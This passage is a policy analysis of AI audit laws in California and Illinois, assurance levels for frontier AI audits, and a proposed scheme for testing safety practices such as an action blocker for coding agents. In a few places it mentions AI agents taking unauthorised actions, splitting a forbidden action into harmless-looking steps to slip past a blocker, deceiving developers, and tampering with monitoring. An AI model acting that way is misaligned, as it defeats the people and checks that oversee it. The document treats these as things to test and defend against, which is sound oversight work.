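Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements and sign a statement that they followed the rules. Anyone can report misconduct through the register's website, and the agency can remove offenders from the register and refer cases to the attorney general.

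Registration is meant to keep out people who break basic rules of conduct, while designation as an IVO is supposed to show expertise. Buyers who treat a registration number as proof of skill make the same mistake as those who take a management certificate as proof that a model is safe.

The bill's rules on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as it advanced. An earlier version banned auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after an audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, unless the agency decides that this breaks the general rule against conflicts of interest.

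Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. The exemption avoids duplicate rules and makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. But a licence to audit accounts doesn't show that someone can judge a test for dangerous capabilities.

The register could also be expensive for small evaluators. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split that cost equally through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a nonprofit with a dozen researchers might not. The state could avoid the problem by paying part of the cost or basing fees on revenue.

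### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large. From 2028, a large developer must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance.

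The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the full text of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking notes.

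The public learns far more from the audit report than from most certificates. The report must describe whether the developer substantially complied with the law and explain any material deviation. It also assesses internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The auditor must disclose its methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

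Even so, the audit mainly tests whether a developer keeps its own promises. One company's framework might commit it to withhold any model that could give a novice expert help with a biological weapon, while another's might promise only that executives will consider the test results before release. Both would address the required subject, but the second company would find it much easier to pass. Like California's fines, the law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The auditor's assessment of internal controls may expose some of this vagueness, because a company will find it hard to describe a control that doesn't restrict what it does.

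Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and the report itself, but it may first redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the complete report. The law exempts complete reports from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently foresaw that the state might sometimes hold one. But an attorney general who suspects that the worst findings were redacted may have to go to court to read them.

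Penalties are modest for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A thorough audit could cost $1 million or more, so the first fine for skipping one might be no higher than the audit fee. Embarrassment would probably deter a well-known developer more than the fine would.

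| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | State-designated verifiers | A public register of auditors | A compulsory yearly audit |
| Who must take part | Nobody | Anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits | Large frontier developers |
| Key date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Register due by 1 January 2029 | Audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
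| What gets reported | Verifiers' methods and changes in their funding | Auditors' registration details | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| Main sanction | Loss of designation | Removal from the register | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois will also collect information that could help show whether the audits work. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Most categories of critical incident require death or injury, although one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. The state's yearly report on incidents, due from 2029, will be anonymous and aggregated, so outsiders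 won't be able to compare a developer's incidents with what its auditor wrote.

### Four levels of assurance

Neither state specifies how thorough an audit has to be in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of thoroughness with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require more access and time, and rely less on the developer's word.

| Level | What auditors can see | Duration | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
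|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Months at least | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
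| AAL-3, high | All models, staff, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware, sites open to surprise inspection | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the developer's tests, check that it had followed its release procedure, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they could account for the developer's computing power and so rule out a large hidden training run. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for an arms-control treaty, where each side assumes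 the other will cheat if it can.

An assurance level describes how sure the auditor is, rather than grading how safe the developer is. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If a developer advertised itself only as "audited at AAL-3", its customers would still need to know what the auditor concluded.

Some invented numbers show why the level matters even when the conclusion is good. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer has a serious hidden flaw, and that audits never raise false alarms. A quick audit would find such a flaw 30 per cent of the time and a deep one 90 per cent of the time. If the quick audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 23 per cent:

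(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 0.23

If the deep audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Both developers could announce that an independent auditor had found no serious problems.

The levels also address what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, a developer may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. Someone who steals the weights can then use the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. The paper therefore recommends auditing the whole company, including its internal use of models, and not just its products.

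Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, given enough investment. They describe the last two dates as uncertain.

An Illinois audit could come close to AAL-2 in its access to documents and internal controls, but the law doesn't expressly require the auditor to test a model. If the developer paid, the audit could not reach AAL-3, which requires someone else to fund it and an oversight body to receive the complete report. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems, and they want assurance to lapse automatically after a material change. Under Illinois law, however, a report stays current until the next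 yearly audit.

### Too few clients and too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue that banning payment by result isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They want auditors to avoid depending heavily on any single client. An accountant with hundreds of clients can do this easily, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. An evaluator that earned equal audit income from four of them would lose a quarter of that income if one left.

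The paper therefore calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, and for a public "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Illinois already has part of what a common fund would need, because the state can charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, as Levi and colleagues note. A similar charge could pay for the audits themselves, and the state could then assign the auditors, as Gujarat's regulator did in the experiment. The Illinois law doesn't provide for either step.

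Money would not immediately produce enough qualified people. When the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade associations opposed AB 1405 in 2025, they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", without common procedures or professional rules. They had an interest in saying so, since a shortage of auditors is a reason to postpone audits, but the complaint was largely accurate. The shortage is also a reason to start building the profession, yet TechNet then opposed the commission that would have written the profession's standards. TechNet could fairly answer that it wanted national or international standards instead of Californian ones.

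*Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems, from the insurer AIUC, and from Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. Several of these organisations would gain work or influence from more demand for audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and some of them could lose money if developers stopped paying auditors directly, as the paper recommends. But their interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone outside the field to check the claim that the benefits of more access outweigh its drawbacks.

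### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Developers have also made promises that go beyond any current law. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

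An evaluator who works inside a company can watch staff make a decision, whereas a yearly auditor has to reconstruct it from records those staff wrote. This could be especially useful for checking how the company uses new models internally, which outsiders rarely see. But evaluators who work beside the staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes awkward. Both companies have already weakened or dropped earlier promises about pausing development.

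The terms of access will therefore matter more than the pledge. Anthropic had set out fairly demanding terms in a June policy proposal, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. An evaluator would see the developer's complete risk report and its most capable models. It would then publish its own review, stating whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate and whether the developer had removed too much from the public version of the report. Apart from confidential information, the evaluator could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

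An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer followed its framework. Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator would also report whether the remaining risk was as low as the developer claimed. That second question is much closer to what the public wants to know, but it is harder to answer and takes more judgement, so two competent evaluators could disagree.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A company could keep its promise to have an external auditor by hiring a team to test one product for three weeks, or by giving a permanent group access to everything. If the signatories announced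 their target assurance levels, outsiders could at least tell such arrangements apart.

### Who wants audits, and why

In 2024 Anthropic said that the law would probably come to require third-party testing, but that industry and government first needed to experiment. By June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to be able to block a release. He compared this to how aviation authorities regulate aircraft. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the Illinois bill.

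Both companies may believe that audits reduce risk, but they also have commercial reasons to support them. They already have frameworks, staff to deal with auditors and high places in the rankings, so an audit would cost each of them proportionately less than it would cost a smaller competitor. A law requiring audits also stops rivals from saving money by skipping them. The $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois weakens this objection, because it exempts small developers.

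Opponents worry most about incompatible state rules. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and TechNet warned that following several sets of "best practices" might complicate compliance without making anyone safer. This is a better argument for a national law than for having no audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of such a law in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The centre would receive the results, which would give it considerably more information than Illinois officials will get, and it could refer problems to the attorney general or suspend an IVO.

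Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the legal duty begins. They work for the law firm Skadden, and lawyers and consultants gain from almost any new rules. The advice is still sensible because a trial gives a company time to fix what the auditor finds. But it would also let a company try out an auditor in private and hire a different one for the official audit if the first proved too strict.

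The first compulsory AI audits in Illinois start in 2028, and California requires none. So 2027 will more likely be a year of preparation than "the year of the AI audit", as an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum predicted to MLex (2026), a legal news service. California legislators repeatedly removed audit requirements from earlier bills, including the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework.

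In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out that act. *Trust but Verify* describes the act's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they claim. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. The act does not require audits, so it provides for relatively little of this verification.

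The report's list of contributors shows how small this field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group, who also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves can spread knowledge to where it is needed, but they also mean that an auditor who criticises a developer may be criticising a former colleague or a future employer. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a waiting period for moves between auditors and developers in either direction.

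## How to build and audit a recognition scheme for AI developers

A recognition scheme could show AI developers which practices to copy if it rewarded only those that had worked in a fair test. An audit doesn't show this, though it can establish whether a developer keeps its promises. Nobody has built the scheme proposed here. Some of its parts come from earlier research, and the table marks the others as new.

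| Choice | Origin | Main cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a named practice with a stated claim | New | Less publicity than a league table | A company with one good practice may be dangerous in other ways |
| Consider every developer | The AI Safety Index, which doesn't wait for applications | Research on companies that won't cooperate | Most of the evidence still comes from willing companies |
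| Require a trial at a second developer | New | Months of a competitor's staff time | The model may be out of date before the trial ends |
| Assign judges at random and pay them from a common fund | The audit experiment in Gujarat | A levy on developers | Few qualified judges have no ties to developers |
| Keep some criteria unannounced | Brundage and colleagues want criteria protected against gaming; the method is new | New criteria for every round | Companies can't prepare for rules they haven't seen |
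| Publish failed trials | New | Some developers will refuse to take part | Attackers learn which defences fail |
| Set an expiry date and grounds for withdrawal | Brundage and colleagues for expiry; the grounds are new | Repeated testing | Models change faster than judges can retest |
| Estimate incidents instead of counting reports | New | Outsiders need access to logs | Companies with many incidents escape blame |

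### Practices instead of companies

A claim must be precise enough that a test could show it to be false. "Our agents are closely supervised" is too vague. Suppose a developer has built an action blocker, a program that checks each step an AI agent is about to take and stops any that the agent has no permission to take. The developer could claim that the blocker stops at least 80 per cent of unauthorised actions by agents that write code, and no more than 1 in 1,000 permitted ones. The developer would also state how many staff and how much computing power the blocker needs.

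The scheme would publish a list of recognised practices without combining them into a company score. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a long dispute about such scores. Supporters value a single number because it attracts the media and policymakers, while critics would publish only the separate indicators because they consider any choice of weights arbitrary. A scheme without totals would probably get fewer headlines, but it would be harder to mistake for a verdict on a whole company. To prevent that mistake in advertising, the organiser could require a developer to name the practice and its claim whenever it mentions the recognition. The scheme would still need company-wide audits, because even an excellent blocker does nothing about stolen model weights.

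To consider every developer, the organiser would first list the practices and record which developers use each one, which have tried and abandoned it, and which disclose nothing about it. SaferAI's item-by-item scores, the basis of its peer ceiling, would be a good starting point because they include promising commitments from small companies. Judges would score each practice on paper, and the organiser would invite the developers with the most promising ones to a trial, even if they had never applied. Developers that disclose nothing still couldn't win, so the organiser should say how many it could assess, for example that it chose the winner from the three of nine developers that disclose how they control their agents.

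### Two trials before recognition

In the first trial, the developer that invented the blocker would assign agent tasks at random to run with or without it, and outsiders would count the unauthorised actions in each group. Random assignment stops the developer from giving the blocker the easy tasks. A second developer would then install the blocker from the written description and repeat the trial. The second trial should show whether the first developer's success depended on something it hadn't mentioned, such as unusually skilled reviewers.

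The second trial also removes lucky results. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate practices work, and that a trial detects a working practice 80 per cent of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5 per cent of the time. After one trial, the scheme would recognise 16 good practices and 4 useless ones. After two, it would recognise about 13 good ones and usually no useless ones. The second trial would therefore also reject about three good practices that passed the first. This assumes that the two trials' errors are independent, so the trials should not share test cases.

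A competitor may not want the trial to succeed, so the common fund should pay its costs and the judges' own engineers should check the installation. If either developer replaces its model during the trial, the judges can run a short set of tests on the new model before deciding.

Trials can't measure how well a practice prevents disasters that have never happened. Judges could hire specialists to simulate an attack or an agent's attempt at sabotage, and should then disclose in any recognition they give that the evidence comes from simulations. Some important practices, such as giving a safety group the power to stop a release, are hard to test even in simulations. If the scheme ignored them, developers might neglect them in favour of practices that win recognition. Publishing a separate list of important but untested practices would reduce this danger, and judges wouldn't have to claim to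 know that those practices work.

### Judges and unannounced criteria

The organiser would choose the judges at random, pay them from a common fund and have others repeat some of their work, as in the Gujarat experiment. The fund would need $6 million to $12 million a year to test ten practices with two trials each, if a trial cost about as much as the lightest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale ($300,000 to $600,000). A levy based on revenue could raise this without driving out small developers.

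Choosing judges at random doesn't help much if everyone in the pool has worked for the same few companies. The organiser should draw judges from each speciality separately, publish their past employers, and let a developer challenge a judge who has a specific conflict of interest. It could also recruit from neighbouring fields, since a statistician who has never worked on AI can check whether a trial was fair.

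Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking only those a company has chosen. The scheme could do this by announcing the subject, the pass mark and half of the test cases, and keeping the other cases secret. For the blocker, an announced case might be an agent that deletes files without permission, and a secret case might be an agent that splits a forbidden action into several harmless-looking steps. Developers couldn't reasonably object to the secret cases, because they would know the subject and the pass mark in advance.

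The organiser could still cheat by changing the sealed cases to suit a favourite. To prevent this, it should deposit a copy with an outside body before the round begins and publish the cases after scoring. Developers could then correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. Published cases can't be reused, so the organiser must keep writing new ones, but the OECD handbook is right that "transparency must be the guiding principle".

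### Failures, expiry and withdrawal

The organiser would register each trial publicly before it starts and publish the result within, say, 60 days. Otherwise, developers could run ten trials and mention only the one that succeeded. If a failure revealed a weakness that attackers could use, the organiser would announce the failure at once but withhold the details until users of the practice had fixed the weakness. Because naming developers whose trials fail would penalise those who experiment, a developer could ask the organiser to leave its name off a failed trial, though readers might still guess it in a field of nine companies.

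Recognition would last for a year, or until a material change such as a new model or a new set of tools for the agents. A full trial after every change would be impractical, so judges could first rerun a few hundred planted actions, which might take hours, and repeat the trial only if the results got worse.

A developer would lose its recognition if it supplied false evidence, stopped using the practice without saying so or refused a check. If later trials showed that the practice didn't work, the organiser would withdraw recognition from every developer recognised for it. The organiser would not withdraw recognition because of an incident alone, since that would give developers a reason to hide incidents.

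### Estimating incidents that nobody reported

The organiser can estimate how many incidents a developer has missed by having two teams search the same logs separately. Suppose the developer's staff find 60 unauthorised actions and outsiders find 40, including 30 that the staff had also found. The staff therefore found 30 of the outsiders' 40, or 75 per cent. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total is about

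60 × 40 / 30 = 80

A developer that reports 60 of an estimated 80 incidents would do better under the scheme than one that reports 10 of 80, even though it reports more incidents. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all incidents are about equally easy to find. If both teams miss the subtle incidents, the estimate will be too low.

The scheme would penalise concealment and leave regulators and courts to punish harm. It would compare incident rates only within a developer, between tasks done with a practice and tasks done without it. Comparing developers with each other would require adjusting for the difficulty of their agents' work, and such adjustments are open to manipulation. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League tables and their limitations*, cite evidence from New York's report cards on heart surgery, which gave surgeons credit for operating on sicker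 patients. After the programme began, the reported rate of congestive heart failure among patients rose from 1.7 per cent in 1989 to 7.6 per cent in 1991. Developers could similarly start describing more of their agents' tasks as difficult.

### Checking the judges

An outside auditor of the scheme would need each judge's scores, the sealed criteria and the full list of candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of auditors, and the same sources could pay for audits of the scheme.

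The auditor would first measure how far judges agree when they score separately, although judges who agree can still share a mistake. Raw agreement can mislead because two people who tick boxes at random also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the judges achieve. Scorers for the 2025 transparency index agreed on 89.4 per cent of items, and those for the White House study on 75.6 per cent. If each scorer awarded points at about the published average rates, chance alone would produce about 50 per cent agreement in both projects, and the kappas would be roughly 0.78 and 0.51. The gap in reliability would then be wider than the raw figures suggest.

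Planted entries can reveal mistakes that judges share, because the auditor knows the right answer. The organiser would warn judges that some entries are fake without saying which. If judges correctly reject 20 out of 20 planted entries with worthless evidence, their true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, so a handful of planted entries isn't enough. The auditor could also write up the same practice with the same evidence in two versions, a polished 60-page document and five plain pages, and send them to different judges at random. If the polished version scored 12 points more on average, the judges would be rewarding presentation.

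The organiser can also compare gains on announced and unannounced criteria. Suppose developers' average score on the announced criteria rises from 50 to 70 in two years, while their score on the unannounced ones rises from 50 to 54. Most of the improvement on the announced criteria is then probably specific to those criteria. The unannounced criteria might be harder to improve on, so the organiser should write one pool of criteria and choose at random which to announce.

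### The AI Safety Index under other weights

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and warns that equal weights can disguise the lack of any evidence for choosing them. In its example, which ranks 23 countries on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, Finland comes first, sometimes jointly, under all five weighting methods, but Norway's place ranges from 5th to 16th. An auditor should therefore recalculate any ranking under several defensible sets of weights. Outsiders can use the Joint Research Centre's COIN Tool for this kind of analysis.

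The Future of Life Institute publishes the domain scores of its Summer 2026 index only as letters, so the table converts them back into the numbers at the bottom of each grade (4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A- and so on, down to 0 for an F). It then applies four sets of weights:

- equal weights for all six domains, as in the index itself;
- weights in proportion to the number of indicators in each domain;
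- one third each for Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, the domains most concerned with severe risks;
- half for Current Harms and a tenth for each of the others.

| | Published score | Equal | By indicators | Severe risks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 2.55 (1) | 2.68 (1) | 2.10 (1) | 2.61 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 2.10 (2) | 2.19 (2) | 1.97 (2) | 2.06 (2) |
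| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 1.95 (3) | 2.10 (3) | 1.77 (3) | 1.97 (3) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 1.05 (4) | 1.06 (4) | 1.00 (4) | 0.91 (6) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (5) | 0.57 (6) | 0.76 (6) | 0.23 (6=) | 1.02 (5) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (6) | 0.68 (5) | 0.84 (5) | 0.23 (6=) | 1.09 (4) |
| xAI | 0.65 (7) | 0.45 (7) | 0.49 (7) | 0.57 (5) | 0.27 (8) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (8) | 0.23 (8) | 0.36 (8) | 0.00 (8=) | 0.42 (7) |
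| Mistral | 0.33 (9) | 0.12 (9) | 0.19 (9) | 0.00 (8=) | 0.07 (9) |

Alibaba Cloud passes Z.ai even with equal weights, which shows how much detail the letter grades lose. An F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7, and Z.ai has more Fs than Alibaba Cloud. The published order is therefore the better guide to how the two companies rank with equal weights.

Meta's fall from fourth to sixth in the last column does not depend on this rounding. The published overall scores fix the sum of each company's six domain scores, and the letter grades limit its Current Harms score. Within those limits, Meta scores at most 1.19 under these weights, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score at least 1.20. Someone who cares mainly about current harms would have good reason to rank both Chinese companies above Meta. xAI's rise to fifth on severe risks is less certain, because its true score could be from 0.57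 to 0.97, which overlaps with Z.ai's range of 0.43 to 0.80.

The top three are much more secure. Each has a higher grade than all of the other six in every domain, so no set of weights can push it below them. FLI says that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, although Anthropic has the same letter grade there. With the other domains weighted equally, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if Risk Assessment made up at least 57 per cent of the total. The choice of weights therefore matters mainly in the lower half of the table. This analysis does not test whether the panel graded the domains correctly.

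Averaging also lets a company offset a low score in one domain with a high score in another. Raising Anthropic's Existential Safety score from 1.3 to 2.3 would add 0.17 to its average, and so would raising its Information Sharing score from 3.3 to 4.3. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, the first change would add 0.24 and the second 0.11. The OECD handbook notes that a geometric mean gives those being ranked a greater incentive to work on their weaknesses. But if an F counts as zero, six of the nine companies would score zero overall, so FLI would need to publish decimal scores before anyone could use this method sensibly.

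### Uncertainty intervals for ranks

Even with fixed weights, a rank can look more precise than it is. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used simulation to calculate uncertainty intervals for ranks. They drew a plausible value for each institution from its estimate and margin of error, ranked the results, and repeated this thousands of times. Each institution's interval covered the middle 95 per cent of its simulated ranks.

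Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied the method to 17 New York heart surgeons, who had each done between 222 and 762 operations. Only five surgeons clearly belonged in the upper or lower half. With a more cautious model that pulls extreme results towards the average, only two did. In a separate analysis of English schools, about two thirds of all pairs of schools could not be told apart, even after adjusting for pupils' earlier results. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter conclude that such rankings can help select institutions for closer study but should not serve as final judgements.

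*Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* reached a similar conclusion about nine British units, the same number as the companies in the index. It found wide, overlapping intervals and large changes in rank over six years, and called the tables unreliable "for indicating best practices". Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, warn that small institutions can get undeserved credit or blame. A developer whose agents do little work would face the same risk, because one incident more or less would change its incident rate considerably.

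The AI Safety Index has a different source of error, the choice of reviewers. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and their grades for a company typically differ from the average by 0.7, about two steps on the scale. If their errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference between two companies' overall scores is about 0.4. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would fall just inside that margin, while Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta would be well outside it. The actual margin could be larger or smaller.

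According to ACA's *Measuring success*, a 2012 British Academy report recommended prominent "health warnings" on league tables. An uncertainty interval beside each rank would be more useful than a general warning, because it would show readers which differences they can trust.

### Why nine companies can't validate a ranking

The auditor's last test is predictive validity, which would compare AI developers' ranks in one edition with their ranks on later harm. tutor2u's *School league tables* reports research by George Leckie and Harvey Goldstein which found that schools' past performance was an imprecise guide to their future performance.

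The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Let d be the difference between a company's two ranks. For n companies,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With nine companies, ρ = 1 − Σd²/120, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks. If the rankings are unrelated, Σd² averages 120 and ρ averages zero. The correlation must reach about 0.70 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. Σd² can therefore be at most 36, which means a typical company's two ranks can differ by only about two places.

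Few useful scores would pass this test. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, an auditor with nine companies would get a significant result only about one time in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, the auditor would need about 85 independent companies.

Repeating the ranking every year adds limited evidence because it covers the same nine companies each time. If four fifths of the variation in both scores and harm comes from lasting differences between companies, the 90 observations from ten annual editions provide only about as much information as 13 independent ones.

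Practices are much easier to test because a single developer can observe them many times. Suppose agents take one unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks and the blocker prevents 30 per cent of these. A trial with 1.5 million tasks in each group would produce about 150 unauthorised actions without the blocker and 105 with it. It would detect a difference of this size about 80 per cent of the time. A developer whose agents do a million tasks a day could finish in three days. The trial should run longer than that, because one software fault can cause dozens of incidents at once, and because it should cover several kinds of task and preferably more than one model.

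The results would also let the auditor check the judges' original paper scores against the effects later measured in trials. At ten practices a year, collecting 85 would take more than eight years. The comparison would be misleading if only high-scoring practices were put through trials, because nobody would know whether the rejected ones worked just as well. The organiser should therefore spend part of the fund on trials of randomly chosen low-scoring practices, even though most will probably fail.
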